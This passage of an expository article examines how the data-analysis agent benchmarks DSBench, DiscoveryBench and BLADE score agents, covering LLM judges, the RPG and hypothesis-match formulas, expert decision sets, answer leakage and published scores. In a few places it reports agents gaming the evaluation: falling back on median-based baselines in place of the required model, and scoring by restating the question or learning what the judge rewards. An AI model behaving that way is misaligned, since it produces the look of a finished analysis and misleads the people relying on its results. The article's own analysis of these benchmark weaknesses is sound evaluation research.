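| "$1,310,000" | False |

The first two answers differ from the reference only in wording, units and format, which a language model handles well. The third is 0.03% too low. The agent may have rounded a growth rate halfway through its calculation or subtracted a $400 expense twice. GPT-4o can't distinguish these cases, and its prompt sets no tolerance, so the grade depends on whatever threshold GPT-4o applies. DSBench's designers could have avoided this by putting a tolerance in the prompt, or by having a program compare the numbers and using GPT-4o only for text. They did check GPT-4o's grades by hand on 100 answers.

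The judge needs the question partly because some questions are multiple-choice. If the stored answer is "C" and the agent replies with a sum of money, GPT-4o has to check which option contains that sum.

Other researchers have since used similar judges on benchmarks that originally had simpler graders. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* used a judge to replace the graders of both InfiAgent-DABench and TableBench, a set of questions about tables. TableBench's original metric was Rouge-L, which measures how much wording two texts share. The study still had to drop TableBench's questions on trend forecasting and chart generation because they had no explicit reference answers.

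### Any method, but only one answer

An agent can solve a DSBench analysis question with a spreadsheet, a Python script or a few lines of algebra, and all three get the same verdict if they produce the same number. This works well when the question specifies exactly what to calculate, as questions in a contest with an answer key should try to do.

Judging whether two answers mean the same works less well when a valid decision changes the number. Suppose a question asks for January's interest on a loan of $1,000,000 at 6% a year. Some lenders treat every month as 30 days and every year as 360, which gives $5,000. Others count the actual days and divide by 365, which gives $5,095.89. If the task's introduction specifies the first convention, $5,095.89 is wrong. If it specifies neither, both answers are defensible, but an agent that answered $5,095.89 would probably fail because GPT-4o would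 compare its answer only with the stored $5,000.

A multiple-choice format might let that agent pass. If the options were $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000, it would probably choose the nearest one and be marked correct. The options then work like wide tolerance bands and have the same drawback, since an agent that was $96 off because of a real error would also pass. An agent that guessed at random would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

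The judge also gives full credit for a correct answer that came from faulty work. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an agent's answer a reader can check by splitting it into separate claims and calculating the share supported by the agent's recorded code, results or reasoning steps. In tests on DSBench and three other benchmarks, this share was 78.52% for GPT-5.4 and 73.57% for Claude-4.5-Opus when each worked in a simple loop with a Python tool. The remaining claims may well be true, but a grader that compares only final answers gives agents no reason to show where their claims came from.

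DSBench reports the results of this half in two ways. Task-level accuracy is the share of all questions that the agent answers correctly. Competition-level accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each contest, so every contest counts equally, however many questions it has. If an agent gets 10 of 20 questions right in one contest and all five in another, its task-level accuracy is 15/25, or 60%, but its competition-level accuracy is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%.

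### Scoring predictions on a common scale

In the modelling tasks, a program scores the agent's predictions with the metric from the original Kaggle contest. But one contest may score accuracy between 0 and 1, while another measures errors in dollars, so a simple average across contests would be meaningless. DSBench puts them on one scale with the Relative Performance Gap (RPG):

RPG = (1/N) × Σ max((pᵢ − bᵢ) / (gᵢ − bᵢ), 0)

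N is the number of tasks, and the sum runs over all of them. For each task i:

- p is the score of the agent's predictions.
- b is the score of a baseline, for which DSBench uses the sample submission file that came with the contest.
- g is the best score in the contest.

Despite the name, a higher RPG is better, because it measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best contest entry the agent has closed. Papers usually report it as a percentage.

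Suppose a contest is scored on accuracy, and the baseline gets 0.50, the best entry 0.90 and the agent 0.82. The agent's score for the task is (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80.

The same formula works when lower numbers are better. Suppose a contest on house prices uses root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses. The baseline's error is $50,000, the best entry's is $20,000 and the agent's is $26,000. The agent's score is (26,000 − 50,000) / (20,000 − 50,000) = −24,000 / −30,000. Both differences are negative, so the signs cancel and the score is again 0.80.

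An agent that does worse than the baseline gets zero rather than a negative score. In the accuracy contest, an agent with 0.40 would otherwise get −0.25, but it gets zero, the same as an agent that copied the sample file. Scores are not capped at 1, so an agent with 0.92 would beat the best entry and score 1.05.

An agent that scores 0.80 on half the tasks and zero on the rest has the same average RPG as one that scores 0.40 on every task. DSBench therefore also reports the Task Success Rate, which measures how often the agent completes the task. That rate shows little about the quality of the modelling, because an agent can complete a task with very crude predictions. In a separate set of prediction tasks, Nie and colleagues found agents falling back on a median-based baseline when the task called for a model that could analyse images. The RPG does penalise this shortcut, since such predictions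 would rarely be much better than a sample file.

Contests with a small gap between the baseline score b and the best entry's score g have an outsized influence. With a baseline of 0.50 and a best entry of 0.90, raising accuracy by 0.01 adds 0.025 to the agent's score for the task. If the baseline were 0.88, the same improvement would add 0.50, or 20 times as much.

The score also depends on the choice of metric. If the house-price contest had used mean squared error instead of its square root, the agent's score would have been 0.87 instead of 0.80, even with the same predictions and the same ranking of the agent, the baseline and the best entry. An RPG of 50% therefore doesn't mean that an agent is half as good as the best human competitors in any general sense.

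### What a prediction score can and can't grade

The RPG accepts any modelling approach because the program scores only the predictions. An agent can fill in missing values or drop the training rows that contain them, and it can fit a linear regression, a set of decision trees or a neural network. Approaches that predict equally well get equal scores and better predictions get higher ones, so nobody has to decide in advance which approaches are valid.

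To score predictions, the program needs a true value for every row of the test data and a metric for how far off a prediction is. House prices meet both conditions because buyers eventually pay a definite amount. There is no such true value or metric for the question of how much a soccer player's skin tone affects his chances of getting a red card. The data records who got red cards, so a contest could ask agents to predict them, but that would be a different task from measuring the effect of skin tone.

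To measure that effect, an analyst has to estimate how referees would have treated the same players if their skin had been lighter or darker. The test data doesn't contain the answer, because each player appears with only one skin tone. Two models could predict red cards equally well and still give different odds ratios for skin tone, perhaps because one controls for position and the other doesn't. The analyst couldn't use their prediction scores to choose between the two estimates.

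A model can predict well and still be useless as an explanation. Suppose the data included how many matches each player was suspended for. Adding this column would make red cards much easier to predict, because a red card usually leads to a suspension. It would also ruin the estimate for skin tone, because the model would be controlling for a consequence of the red card. A contest that included the column would reward agents for using it, even though a competent analyst studying referee bias would leave it out.

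The submission doesn't include a written explanation, so an agent could describe its model wrongly, or not at all, and get the same score.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 DSBench paper, the best agent answered 34.12% of the analysis questions correctly. People scored 64.06%, but only on a sample of ten contests, so the 30-point gap is approximate.

On the modelling tasks, the highest RPG in the paper was 45.52%, from GPT-4 running in AutoGen, a framework for building agents. The abstract gives the results of "the best agent" as 34.12% on analysis and an RPG of 34.74% on modelling. The lower RPG probably belongs to the agent that did best on the analysis questions. Measuring later progress from the abstract's RPG would overstate it by almost 11 points.

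| Source | System | Analysis accuracy | Modelling RPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSBench, 2024 | Best agent on each half | 34.12% | 45.52% |
| DSBench, 2024 | People, on ten sampled contests | 64.06% | – |
| *DatawiseAgent*, March 2025 | DatawiseAgent with GPT-4o | – | 53.18% |
| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | VeriGraph-14B | 70.16% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | VeriGraph-8B | 66.43% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen3-32B with Python | 56.44% | – |
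| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.4 with Python | 53.07% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude-4.5-Opus with Python | 53.07% | – |
| Jin and colleagues, June 2026 | DeepAnalyze, a specialised data agent | 47.64% | – |

*DatawiseAgent* had the best score of any automated system when it came out, though still below the human score. The run cost $18.49, or about 25 cents per task. Four months later, OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that its new agent had beaten human performance on DSBench by a wide margin.

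If OpenAI used the human baseline from the DSBench paper, its ChatGPT agent got more than 64% of the analysis questions right in July 2025. GPT-5.4, a newer model, got only 53% in the tests by Jin and colleagues. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because ChatGPT agent had its own virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, whereas GPT-5.4 had only a Python tool in the 2026 tests. The browser could also have given ChatGPT agent an unfair advantage, because contest questions and solutions are sometimes available online. OpenAI described precautions against looking up answers on another test, Humanity's Last Exam, but didn't mention any for DSBench.

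The 2026 scores are hard to compare even with one another, because the systems may have answered different sets of questions. Jin and colleagues say the benchmark has 466 questions, but their scores for GPT-5.4, Claude-4.5-Opus and all the other general-purpose models match whole numbers of correct answers out of 326. For example, 53.07% is 173 out of 326, and no whole number out of 466 gives that percentage. The DeepAnalyze score matches 222 out of 466. The scores for the two VeriGraph models match neither total, perhaps because they are averages of several runs.

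To measure how much complete worked solutions had helped VeriGraph-8B, Jin and colleagues also trained a version without them. Its accuracy fell from 85.99% to 26.46% on InfiAgent-DABench and from 73.58% to 6.22% on TableBench, but rose from 66.43% to 69.63% on DSBench. A model that had become so much worse at data analysis should not have improved on DSBench. It may have guessed well on the multiple-choice questions, the LLM judge may have been too lenient, or the published figure may be wrong. Until someone explains the increase, VeriGraph's lead over GPT-5.4 and Claude on DSBench is weak evidence that it is better at data analysis.

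Models have improved since 2024, though. In the same tests, Claude-4.5-Opus scored 30.67% without running any code, not far below the best agent's score in the original paper.

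## Matching a stated hypothesis to a published one: DiscoveryBench

A DSBench analysis answer is usually a number or one of several options, so GPT-4o can mark it true or false. Research findings are harder to mark that way because they can be partly right. For example, "dark-skinned players get more red cards" can be right about the direction of an effect but vague about its size, or true of defenders but not goalkeepers. *DiscoveryBench*, by Majumder, Surana and colleagues, therefore gives partial credit. A judge breaks the agent's finding into parts and compares each one with a reference finding, usually taken from a published paper.

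### Context, variables and relationship

Majumder and colleagues define a hypothesis as a statement about the world that someone can check against a dataset. They write every hypothesis in the form "under context c, variables v have relationship r".

- The context limits where the statement applies, as in "for men over the age of 30". A hypothesis with no stated limits applies to the whole dataset.
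- The variables are the things that the statement connects. One is the target, or outcome, and the rest are independent variables that might explain it.
- The relationship is how they are connected, such as "inversely proportional" or "quadratic".

The soccer study's median result fits this form. The context is players in the top men's divisions of four countries, the variables are skin tone and red cards, and the relationship is that the darkest-skinned players have 31% higher odds of a red card than the lightest-skinned.

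A single sentence can also contain several hypotheses. For example, "A product's popularity rises with age among men under 20 but falls with age among men over 40" contains two sub-hypotheses, each with its own context and relationship.

### From published analyses to questions

The 264 real tasks draw on more than 20 papers in sociology, biology, economics, engineering, the humanities and meta-science (research about research). Majumder and colleagues looked for suitable papers in two ways. They started with well-known public datasets, such as the US National Longitudinal Surveys, and tried to reproduce published analyses of them in Python, which took up to 90 hours of work per dataset and failed about 30% of the time. They also searched 785 entries in Zenodo, a public research archive, for papers with shared code. Over 85% of these had missing code, code that was hard to translate into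 Python, or data that wasn't open. The team shortlisted 14, and three passed every check.

When a published finding was successfully replicated, DiscoveryBench included the data, the finding and the steps that led to it. It also included some findings that the data supported but the papers hadn't reported. An agent can't have memorised those from the papers, but no journal reviewer had checked them.

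The team turned findings into questions by masking the context, the variables or the relationship between them. One reference hypothesis is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on college completion for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). The question asks how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, so the agent knows the context and variables but has to discover the relationship. Some findings also have an easy and a hard version. In the easy one, the data might include a column for body mass index, while in the hard one the agent has to calculate it from height and weight. The 264 tasks come from 158 distinct hypotheses.

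The grader scores the agent's hypothesis but not its method, because several methods can lead to the same finding. Majumder and colleagues say they also made sure that each question has only one answer, which assumes that valid methods agree in their conclusions. The reanalyses by Aczel and colleagues reached the original paper's conclusion 74% of the time, so the assumption would often hold for a broad conclusion such as "the effect is positive". It would hold less often for the specific findings that DiscoveryBench asks for.

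The 903 synthetic tasks avoid part of this problem because their data comes from known formulas. A language model generated a subject area, a hypothesis and a tree of variables for each task. In one example, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance and colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars. A program filled in random values for size and density, then calculated colour, then visibility. It also added noise and missing values, and the data includes irrelevant columns. Removing an intermediate column makes the task harder. Without colour, for example, the agent has to work out how visibility depends on size and density.

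### The hypothesis match score

The hypothesis match score (HMS) runs from 0 to 100. In the original 2024 version, the judge was a preview release of GPT-4, and the grading had four steps:

1. The judge splits the reference and the agent's hypothesis into sub-hypotheses, and lists the context, variables and relationship of each.
2. It pairs sub-hypotheses whose contexts mean the same thing. The number of matches gives an F1 for the contexts.
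3. For each pair, it counts the variables on each side and the variables they share, allowing for different wording. These counts give an F1 for the variables.
4. For each pair, it compares the relationships. The agent gets 100 for a very similar relationship, 50 for a broader one that includes the reference, and 0 for a different one. For example, "positive" is broader than "positive and linear".

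The full formula is:

HMS = context F1 × (1/|M|) × Σ (variable F1 × relationship score)

M is the set of matched pairs, |M| is its size, and the sum is over all pairs in M. If no contexts match, the context F1 is zero and so is the HMS.

Suppose a reference hypothesis states that income rises linearly with years of schooling for both women and men, but more steeply for men. An agent analyses only the women and reports that their income rises with schooling and age.

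| Part | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The agent's one context matches, but the reference has two (precision 1, recall 1/2) | 0.667 |
| Variables | Income and schooling match, but age is extra (precision 2/3, recall 1) | 0.8 |
| Relationship | "Rises" is broader than "rises in a straight line" | 50 |

The HMS is 0.667 × 0.8 × 50, or about 27. If the formula averaged the three parts, the same answer would get about 66. Multiplying makes sense for the relationship, because a hypothesis that names the right people and variables but gets the effect backwards is wrong. But it also heavily penalizes an incomplete answer like this one, even though everything the agent said about women may be true.

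The score also depends on whether the judge treats a part of the hypothesis as context or as a variable. In the example about product popularity, Majumder and colleagues list gender as a variable, even though it only limits the context to men. If the judge did the same in the income example, the agent would have three of four variables correct, and its score would rise to about 29.

### The change to the score in 2025

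The version of *DiscoveryBench* published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 has a simpler formula. The judge no longer splits a hypothesis into sub-hypotheses. It extracts one overall context from each side, and the context score is 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 if they aren't:

HMS = 100 × context score × variable F1 × relationship score

The relationship score is now 1, 0.5 or 0, which is only a change of scale. The context rule affects the final score more. In the income example, the old formula gave the agent 27. Now, a judge that considers "women" different from "women and men" would give it 0, while one that accepts the difference would give it 100 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 40.

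An all-or-nothing rule might be expected to lower scores, yet most scores on the real tasks rose.

| System | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing code step by step (ReAct) | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o, writing all its code at once (CodeGen) | 15.5 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3, CodeGen | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3, no data | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o, told its score and allowed to retry (Reflexion) | 24.5 | 24.6 |

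One likely reason is that the old formula penalised extra detail. If the judge split an agent's answer into three sub-hypotheses and only one matched the reference's single context, precision was 1/3 and the context F1 was 0.5, which halved the score. The new formula has no such penalty, although extra variables still lower the score.

The team also may not have rescored every system. All three models that answered without data have the same scores in both versions to one decimal place, which would be surprising if the judge had applied a new formula to them. Comparisons between rows of the 2025 table may therefore mix the two formulas.

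### How a valid finding loses points

Majumder and colleagues argue that grading only the outcome is enough because their reference hypotheses are so specific that an agent would be very unlikely to reach one by luck or by an invalid method. An agent might guess that a correlation is positive, but it couldn't guess the exact coefficient.

This is a reasonable defence against lucky guesses, but a specific reference also makes it easier to reject valid work. An agent that controls for parents' education when studying college completion will get coefficients that differ from 0.4995 and 0.4467, even if its choice is better than the published one. The judge's instructions include no rule for how close two numbers must be, only the categories "very similar", "similar but more general" and "different". The middle category doesn't fit two different coefficients, such as 0.45 and 0.50, so the judge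 has to choose between the other two without a threshold.

Three graded answers in the 2025 paper show how the score works in practice:

- One question asks in which century house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. The reference is "around 1000 BCE" and the agent answered "the 10th century BCE". It scored 100, although exact match would have rejected it.
- Another asks which format people use most often to document the requirements of machine-learning projects, after bootstrapping (estimating uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data). The agent correctly answered "notebooks" but left out the percentage and confidence interval in the reference. It scored 50.
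- The last asks about the relationship between how fast fish species evolve longer bodies and how fast new species form. The reference is that there is no significant relationship. The agent found a highly significant positive one, which explained about 18% of the variation, and scored 0.

The half credit for "notebooks" is defensible because the agent skipped the bootstrapping mentioned in the question. The score of 0 for the fish example is harder to defend. Majumder and colleagues attribute the agent's answer to impatience, since it ran a simple analysis when it should have used a regression that accounts for several factors. Such a regression is a good way to study whether one rate affects the other, but the question is only about "the nature of the relationship" between them, and two rates can be clearly related before an analyst controls for anything else. As with the soccer teams that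 did or didn't control for position, the two analyses may answer different questions, yet the score treats the agent's answer as simply wrong.

If the red-card study were a DiscoveryBench task, a team that matched the reference relationship could still lose points for naming the variables it controlled for. Suppose the reference mentions only skin tone and red cards, while the team writes that the relationship holds "after controlling for position and height". The judge is instructed to count every variable a hypothesis mentions, so the team's precision would be 2/4 and its F1 0.67, giving it 67 points instead of 100.

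Even the synthetic tasks allow more than one true description. Because size and density determine a galaxy's colour, an agent could report that its visibility depends on distance and colour, or on distance, size and density. If the data included all of these columns and the reference used the first description, an agent that gave the second would get an F1 of 0.57, because it would match two of the reference's three variables (visibility and distance) and add two others.

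A mismatch in context is worse because the answer then gets no credit for anything else. Contexts can also fail to match for superficial reasons. One reference hypothesis is that urban land use in Catalonia increased invasion by introduced agricultural and forestry plants more than by introduced garden plants. Majumder and colleagues list the land use and the types of plant as context, and the rate of invasion as the variable. But plant type could just as well be a variable, because the hypothesis compares two types of plant. The judge extracts each hypothesis's context separately, so it might include plant type in one context but not the other. The agent could then score 0 for a sentence that means the same as the reference.

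Majumder and colleagues also gave one agent, DataVoyager, extra information about archaeology, and its score on the archaeology tasks rose from 9.9 to 25.4. This suggests that the question and data alone often weren't enough to lead an agent to the reference. It doesn't prove that the questions were ambiguous, because a trained archaeologist might not have needed the extra information.

The score can also be too generous, since an agent that drops the wrong rows but still finds the expected relationship can get 100. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), which turns DiscoveryBench tasks into exercises where the agent works with a simulated researcher, warns that the HMS measures agreement with the reference and doesn't verify that the agent did its analysis correctly. It therefore records the agent's evidence separately.

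Some newer benchmarks avoid relying on one expected finding. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives null results and counterexamples the same standing as positive findings, and rewards checks such as controls and robustness tests. With such a grader, the agent in the fish example could have earned credit for a well-supported result that differed from the published one. However, this kind of grading may make it harder to tell agents apart. Four coding agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, and no two scores differed by a statistically reliable amount. But all four agents used the same underlying model, so they may have been about equally good.

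### Questions that give away the answer

Each question masks one part of a hypothesis and states the other two, so an agent may be able to score points without opening the data. For the question about college completion, it can copy the context and variables, then guess that the effect is larger for women. This guess has the right direction but no coefficients, so a judge would probably call it broader than the reference and give it 50 points. At that score, an agent that picked the direction at random would average 25 on questions like this, which is about what the best system in the 2024 paper averaged on all the real tasks. Answers are harder to guess when the question hides the variables.

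Majumder and colleagues tested for guessing by giving models only the question and a description of the dataset. GPT-4o refused to guess and scored 0, and the preview version of GPT-4 scored 4.7. Llama-3 scored 11.5, only 0.6 points below the 12.1 it scored when it could write code to analyse the data. In the 2025 version the gap is 7.4 points, if the two scores are comparable.

The no-data test was meant to measure how much models remembered of the published papers, but a model can also score well by rephrasing the question. *GenoMAS* (Liu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested a team of cooperating agents on 20 biology tasks from DiscoveryBench, and also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each question without any analysis. On nine tasks, Claude's answers averaged about 70, mostly by repeating what the question already said. That is close to the practical maximum, since the judge gave exact copies of the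 reference hypotheses only 85. On the other 11 tasks, Claude's answers averaged about 1.5.

A model that answered without analysing the data would average (9 × 70 + 11 × 1.5) / 20, or about 32, over all 20 tasks. Someone who saw only that average might think the model was analysing data about as well as the best published agents.

The figure may not apply to the rest of the benchmark. Half of these tasks come from DiscoveryBench's small training set, and all are about fish or plants. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may score answers from the same model higher than GPT-4 would. The best agent without feedback scored 0% on biology in the 2024 paper, so a score of 70 for guessing is hard to explain unless the tasks, the model or the judge made a large difference. But even if leakage is much less common in the other tasks, it is a serious problem for a benchmark on which top scores are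 in the thirties.

Liu, Li and Wang therefore reported results only for the 11 tasks that the model couldn't answer without analysis.

| System (all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write code) | HMS on the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| GenoMAS without code review | 30.3 |
| GenoMAS | 29.4 |
| One agent that fixes its own errors | 13.6 |
| GenoMAS without guided planning | 11.1 |
| DiscoveryBench's own coding agent | 8.1 |
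| No analysis | 1.5 |

The scores now separate systems that analyse the data from one that doesn't. Choosing tasks with low no-analysis scores guarantees a low score in the last row, but it doesn't explain the large gaps among the other systems. Liu, Li and Wang attribute GenoMAS's lead to its planning stage, which directs it towards regressions with several control variables. The references come from analyses of the same kind, so part of the lead may reflect better analysis in general, and part may reflect a preference for the methods the original researchers happened to use.

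Some questions have a different shortcut because their tables are small enough to read. Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse (2026), in *Agentics 2.0*, tested a system that passed tables directly to a language model without fitting any statistical models. On five of the datasets, including one with six two-row files, it was competitive with agents that wrote code. On three survey datasets with between 8,773 and 12,686 rows, it solved no problems. Reading a two-row table is a valid way to answer a question about it, but tasks with such small tables reveal little about an agent's statistical judgement.

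### Scores since 2024

The highest score on the real tasks in the original 2024 paper was 24.5, from GPT-4o with oracle feedback. The agent was told its HMS after each attempt and could try again, up to three attempts in all. An analyst working on a new question would not have this feedback, and without it the best score was 16.3. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o scored 24.4 without feedback and 24.6 with it, so the often-quoted peak of 25% can refer to results with or without feedback.

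AstaBench, a collection of tests for AI research agents, later included DiscoveryBench and published a leaderboard. In March 2026, Gliozzo and colleagues cited 33.7, from an agent using ReAct, as the best score on that leaderboard. Their own system averaged 37.27, but on only 186 of the 239 test tasks, because they left out one of the ten test datasets and two other problems. The system's 3.6-point lead may be partly due to which tasks they left out.

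In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL* (July 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 35.2 for SciDisco-14B, a fairly small model they had trained to analyse scientific data step by step.

| Source | System | Judge | HMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DiscoveryBench*, 2024 | GPT-4o with oracle feedback | GPT-4 preview | 24.5 |
| *DiscoveryBench*, 2025 | GPT-4o with ReAct | GPT-4 preview | 24.4 |
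| Gliozzo and colleagues, March 2026 | Agentics 2.0 (186 tasks) | GPT-4o | 37.27 |
| Xu and colleagues, July 2026 | SciDisco-14B | GPT-5 Mini | 35.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, July 2026 | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5 Mini | 34.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 Mini | 28.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | 26.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 Mini | 13.2 |

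A difference of a few points between papers means little because the papers use different judges. GPT-4o scored 13.2 in Xu and colleagues' tests but between 20.8 and 24.4 in the 2025 DiscoveryBench paper, depending on the type of agent. The agents' set-ups also differed, so the judge may not account for the whole gap.

Comparisons within one paper are safer. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and raised its DiscoveryBench score from 20.0 to 35.2. On DABstep's questions about payments data, the same training raised the average from 12.4% to only 17.8%, well below the 38.9% of another specialised model. The training tasks resembled DiscoveryBench in asking the model to evaluate a scientific hypothesis, so some of the larger gain on DiscoveryBench may come from learning what sort of statement the judge scores highly.

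Gliozzo and colleagues found that all their systems still scored lowest when they had to find the variables themselves. The systems scored highest on questions that hid the context, whereas in the 2024 paper the easiest questions were those that hid the relationship. Questions that hide the variables are also the most likely to have several defensible answers, since a dataset can have dozens of columns that overlap in meaning.

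None of these tests included the strongest models of 2026, which might score much higher. Future scores will be harder to trust because the reference answers are now public and could end up in training data. Neither version of *DiscoveryBench* reports how well human analysts do on the same questions, so a score of 35 is hard to interpret. It would show that agents are still poor at this work if competent researchers working independently averaged 90, but if they averaged 45, much of the shortfall would come from the grader's reliance on a single finding.

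## Building a set of acceptable analytic decisions from experts: BLADE

DiscoveryBench lets an agent use any method but accepts only one finding. BLADE grades an agent's decisions, not its conclusion, by comparing them with the decision set, which contains the choices that experts accepted as justifiable. If the set includes both position and height as control variables, an agent can get credit for either.

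### How 11 analysts built the set

Gu and colleagues took their 12 research questions from published papers, many-analyst studies and statistics textbooks. One is whether people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names. Another is how age, sex and help from other chimpanzees affect a chimpanzee's skill at cracking nuts. Eight of the 12 datasets appear in textbooks, so language models have probably seen worked analyses of them.

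The team recruited analysts through social media and personal contacts, and selected them by their CVs and a trial analysis. The final 11 had an average of six years' experience and became co-authors of the paper. Seven were graduate students, three were data scientists and one was a quantitative researcher in finance. Choosing the right variables often depends on knowing the subject, but the analysts' expertise was mainly statistical. Three of the questions are about evolutionary biology, and none of the analysts listed an occupation in that field.

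The work had four stages:

1. After training on a worked example, the analysts analysed the data independently and recorded every decision they made.
2. GPT-4 received the research question, a description of the data and the decisions recorded so far, and suggested additional ones.
3. The analysts labelled one another's decisions, and about 40 of GPT-4's suggestions per person and dataset, as justifiable or unjustifiable. They could also add decisions that they had overlooked.
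4. The group met to settle disagreements and agree on the final set.

The second and third stages were meant to widen the set beyond what each analyst had thought of alone. GPT-4's two prompts covered only variables and transformations, so alternative statistical models had to come from the analysts.

### Variables, transformations and models

BLADE divides an analysis into three kinds of decision. The first is the choice of conceptual variables. These are the ideas an analyst wants to measure, and each serves as an outcome, independent variable or control. In the soccer study, for example, an analyst could control for a player's physicality because it might affect how referees see him.

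The data has no column for physicality, so the analyst then has to choose a transformation, a step that turns the existing data into something usable. One option is to calculate body mass index from height and weight. Dropping players who have no skin-tone rating is also a transformation.

Finally, the analyst chooses variables and a statistical model, such as a logistic regression that estimates the odds of a red card from skin tone and body mass index.

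| Kind of decision | Soccer question | All 12 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual variables | 16 | 118 |
| Transformations | 77 | 246 |
| Statistical models | 41 | 172 |
| Total | 134 | 536 |

Treating these decisions separately allows partial credit. An agent can get credit for realising that physicality matters even if it measures it badly.

The soccer question accounts for a quarter of all the decisions. The question of whether a simplified web page layout helps people with dyslexia read faster has only 54, including 12 models. Some datasets need more preparation than others, but the smaller sets of decisions may also be less complete.

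### Where the experts disagreed

Gu and colleagues report how often the experts agreed on two of the three kinds of decision.

| Source of the decision | Conceptual variables | Transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 27% |

These figures are probably the share of decisions that every reviewer approved, since Gu and colleagues later say that fewer than a third of GPT-4's suggestions won unanimous approval. They can't be the average agreement between pairs of reviewers, because when three or more people answer a yes-or-no question, at least a third of the pairs must agree, and both of GPT-4's figures are lower than that.

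If so, about one in five of the variables that experts chose for their own analyses, and one in four of the transformations, drew an objection from at least one colleague. The experts seem to have agreed slightly more on what to measure than on how to measure it. For instance, two analysts might both want to control for physicality but disagree about whether body mass index measures it well in athletes.

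GPT-4's prompts asked for decisions that differed from those the experts had already listed, which ruled out the most obvious choices, so its low figures don't necessarily mean that it had poor judgement. That restriction may also explain why its variables did worse than its transformations, because a dataset usually supports only a limited number of relevant concepts but many ways to calculate each one.

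Unanimity is also a demanding standard. If each reviewer independently approved 80% of suggestions, three reviewers would all approve 51% of them, but ten would all approve only 11%. The 13% figure therefore doesn't show whether most experts rejected GPT-4's variables, which would mean the suggestions were probably bad, or a few experts rejected each one, which would mean many were contested.

Experts in other settings have agreed less. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers of 107 manuscripts agreed 52% of the time on whether the statistical analyses were appropriate and well described. The comparison is loose, since those reviewers judged a paper's whole statistical treatment, while BLADE's experts judged single decisions after shared training. But it suggests that a different panel might have accepted a different set of decisions.

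The final discussion could also have narrowed the set. In *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, three reviewers rated studies of COVID-19 policies, first separately and then together. Their separate ratings of overall strength agreed only slightly better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement). After discussion, they settled on the lowest of the separate ratings in 21 of 27 cases. The reviewers took this as a sign that discussion reveals real flaws. If BLADE's discussions had the same effect, they would have removed mistakes, but probably also some unusual decisions that only one expert knew how to defend.

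### The multiple-choice questions

Gu and colleagues also used the experts' verdicts to write 188 multiple-choice questions, in which the agent picks the most or least justifiable option. Twenty are about which conceptual variable to use, and 168 are about how to transform the data to measure a given variable.

One question asks for the least justifiable way to measure how feminine a hurricane's name is. The options include a simple average of two sets of ratings, an average that weights them 9 to 32, and an average taken after dropping a storm that killed 1,833 people. The last is presumably the answer, because dropping a storm doesn't help measure how feminine a name is. An analyst might still have good reasons to leave out such an extreme storm elsewhere in the analysis.

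An option counts as justifiable only if all the experts agreed that it was, and as unjustifiable if a majority thought it was unjustifiable. With seven reviewers, an option with four or more rejections would be unjustifiable, and one with one to three rejections would fall into neither category.

Options that this rule labels justifiable are fairly safe, since no reviewer objected to them, but an option labelled unjustifiable can still have had several defenders. Of the ten analysis teams in the soccer study that reconsidered whether to control for league or club, four kept club in their final models. If those ten teams had been the reviewers and had voted in line with their final models, the rule would have labelled club unjustifiable by six votes to four.

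The rule also leaves out many of the disputed decisions, so the questions mostly test whether an agent can recognise clear cases. Some wrong options are even easier to reject, because the experts had written them to measure a different variable. The best general-purpose models did well on these questions in 2024. But their overall accuracy shows little about how well they choose variables, because an agent could get all 20 questions about choosing variables wrong and still score 89%.

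### Valid decisions that nobody listed

When an agent runs its own analysis, BLADE treats any decision outside the set as wrong, so a sound choice that none of the experts considered lowers the agent's precision. The problem could get worse as agents improve, because an agent with better judgement than the experts would make more valid choices that the experts had missed.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) give some idea of how much a fixed list can miss. They used language models to catalogue the decisions in 223 analyses of the soccer data, 19 by human teams from the original study and 204 by AI agents that Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The catalogue contains 317 points at which analysts could choose differently, with 777 options in total, while BLADE lists 134 decisions for the same question.

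The gap overstates how much BLADE missed. Balaji and colleagues kept options separate when they were unsure whether two were the same, so they consider their counts too high. They also included every option an analyst had used, valid or not, and some AI agents had instructions to search for results that supported the hypothesis. Most decision points came up in only a few analyses. The 40 that came up in more than ten are more reliable, and all 40 reappeared when the team repeated the process from scratch.

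But a list can miss even common decisions. Bertran and colleagues had written a codebook for these analyses, with 11 main decision points. Balaji and colleagues found that it lacked 60% of the most common decision points in their own catalogue, including several that came up in over half of the analyses. BLADE's longer list would probably cover more of them, though nobody seems to have made that comparison.

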